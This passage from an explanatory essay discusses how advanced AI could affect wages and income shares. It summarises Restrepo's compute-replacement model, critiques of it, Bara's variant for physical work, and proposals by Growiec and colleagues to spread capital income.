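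Imas answered that returns on capital would fall once most people had enough machines, so the rich would have less reason to invest and would spend more. He added that past tycoons wanted admiration, and many eventually built libraries. Trammell and Patel replied that great fortunes have tended to break up because their owners died and left them to heirs or foundations that spent them. Longer lives or better-designed trusts could change that. Imas conceded that he had no answer if wealth became so concentrated that a few unusual people decided what the economy produced.

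Imas and Trammell also disagreed about legally protected professions. Imas noted that licensing and legal responsibility will keep people in some jobs even if nobody values dealing with a person. Trammell expects those protections to be temporary, since countries that let AI do such work will tend to outcompete the rest. The protections may still last a long time if voters in the countries that keep them are content with human lawyers and judges.

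### Restrepo and the price of replacing a worker

Restrepo (2025), in *We Won’t be Missed*, studies an economy in which AI can do every kind of work given enough compute, and compute grows without limit. He divides work into bottleneck and supplementary work. Bottleneck work has to expand for the economy to keep growing, or else its price rises without limit. He suggests energy and food production, scientific research and national security as examples. The economy can grow indefinitely without more supplementary work, and the price of that work doesn't rise without limit. Supplementary work may include hospitality, crafts, design and perhaps academic economics.

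In Restrepo's model, AI eventually does every kind of bottleneck work (work that is essential for growth), though people may do some of it too. If only people did one of these jobs, growth elsewhere would keep raising its value until it was worth using compute to do it. Some supplementary work, which isn't essential for growth, may stay with people permanently because it never becomes valuable enough to automate.

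Once AI can do a job, the worker's wage depends on how much compute it would take to replace her. Suppose replacing an accountant for a year takes 100 units of compute, and each unit could produce $800 worth of something else. An employer would then pay her up to $80,000, because hiring her frees compute worth that much. If better software halved the compute needed for accounting but not for other work, the limit would drop to about $40,000. If a waiter's job is not worth automating, his wage is lower than the cost of the compute needed to replace him.

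If all work is bottleneck work, total output in the long run is

$$Y = p\,(Q + H)$$

where Q is the economy's compute, H is the compute it would take to replace all human workers, and p is the output from one unit of compute. Workers' share of income is then H/(Q + H). Take H as 100 units. When Q is also 100, workers receive half of all income. When Q reaches 9,900, output is 50 times as large and workers receive 1%. Their total pay hasn't fallen, but it has stopped growing while everything else has multiplied.

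Restrepo cites rough estimates that a human brain performs 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁸ operations a second and that all the world's computers together can perform about 10²¹. On those figures, the computers match 1,000 to 100,000 brains, so the economy is still very far from the long-run result.

Restrepo also argues that total wages would be higher than before AI. If they weren't, workers could move to a zone without AI, produce what they used to and earn their old wages. The argument holds only if labour and compute are the only scarce inputs. If the zone also needs farmland, its farmers must outbid the owners of data centres and robot factories, and he accepts that his proof then fails. He expects AI to ease this problem by increasing the supply of usable land and energy.

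In *Discussion* (2025), Neil Thompson, Danial Lashkari and Omeed Maghzian are less confident that workers would gain. They note that Restrepo compares full automation with an economy with none, whereas workers today would be moving from partial to full automation. They also cite research showing that wages have fallen when machines took over the most expert parts of a job. Even if total wages rose, someone whose own skill had lost its value could still be worse off.

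In Restrepo's model, how suddenly that happens depends on what limits AI. If a method for automating a job already exists but compute is scarce, workers leave the job gradually as compute gets cheaper. If compute is plentiful but no method exists yet, wages can drop suddenly when someone finds one.

Restrepo disagrees most clearly with Imas about the human touch. He assumes that enough compute can make up for it, and asks whether you would still insist on a human therapist if a tireless AI with the skills of the world's best therapists were always available. Thompson and colleagues reply that compute could hardly replace athletes, because spectators care about human effort and achievement. They also point out that Restrepo's equations leave out how people change what they spend money on as they get richer, which is central to Imas's argument. (Lashkari also worked on the income study that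 Imas cites.) Wages for work done in person could keep rising with the economy if some people refuse any substitute for a person and spend more on such services as they get richer. If they would accept a good enough machine, its cost limits those wages.

### If machines take longer to learn physical work

*Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (Bara, 2025) changes one assumption in Restrepo's model. It assumes that physical work needs far more compute than mental work. In the paper's example, replacing an hour of physical work takes ten million times as much compute as replacing an hour of thinking, and the two kinds of work contribute equally to output. Workers receive all the income at first. Their share falls to half when AI takes over mental work, after about 11.5 years, and to zero when it takes over physical work, after about 92 years.

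These dates are only illustrations. The example has about half a million workers, and its starting figure for compute per year appears to be an estimate of the world's AI compute per second. With a full year's compute instead, AI could already do all the mental work at the start and would take over physical work in about six years.

The order of events is more useful than the dates. While physical work still needs people, they must receive some income, and if machines can never do some essential physical task, workers' share of income never falls to zero. That share stays at half in the example because Bara sets the elasticity of substitution (σ) between mental and physical work at 1. At σ = 0.5, physical workers' share would instead climb towards 100% as thinking became abundant. But displaced office workers would compete for the same jobs, which is why wages eventually fall in some of Kording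 and Marinescu's simulations. An electrician's pay would therefore depend on how many people could retrain as electricians and how soon robots could do the work.

### Who owns the scarce inputs

If robots do learn physical work, income will go mostly to the owners of machines. In *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026) assume that copying software is almost instant but building compute and robots takes time. Compute and robots are therefore the essential inputs that grow most slowly, and in the model their share of income rises towards 100%.

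That matters because everyone has one brain, but some people own far more capital than others. Economists measure inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone has the same amount and 1 when one person has everything. Growiec and colleagues cite American figures of 0.42 for income before redistribution, 0.75 for wealth and more than 0.9 for shares in public companies. They favour policies that spread income from capital, either by giving people shares or by taxing capital to pay everyone an income. Imas worries that relying on a government payment would leave people dependent on whoever was in power, and thinks owning shares would make them more secure. It is hard to know, though, which shares to give them.

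Fewer people would need such help if competition kept AI cheap. Imas contrasted electricity, whose users received much of the benefit, with social media, where the platforms kept most of the profit. If free models stay only a few months behind the best ones, AI companies will struggle to charge high prices, and more of the gain will go to their customers. The owners of chips and power stations could still charge a lot until others had built enough of both.

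So far, AI has not visibly shifted income from workers to owners. Most of the fall in workers' share of American business income since 2000 came before today's AI models existed, and in data up to early 2026, Haver Analytics sees no further fall due to AI. Even the earlier fall is disputed, since Imas cites research that attributes it to changes in accounting.
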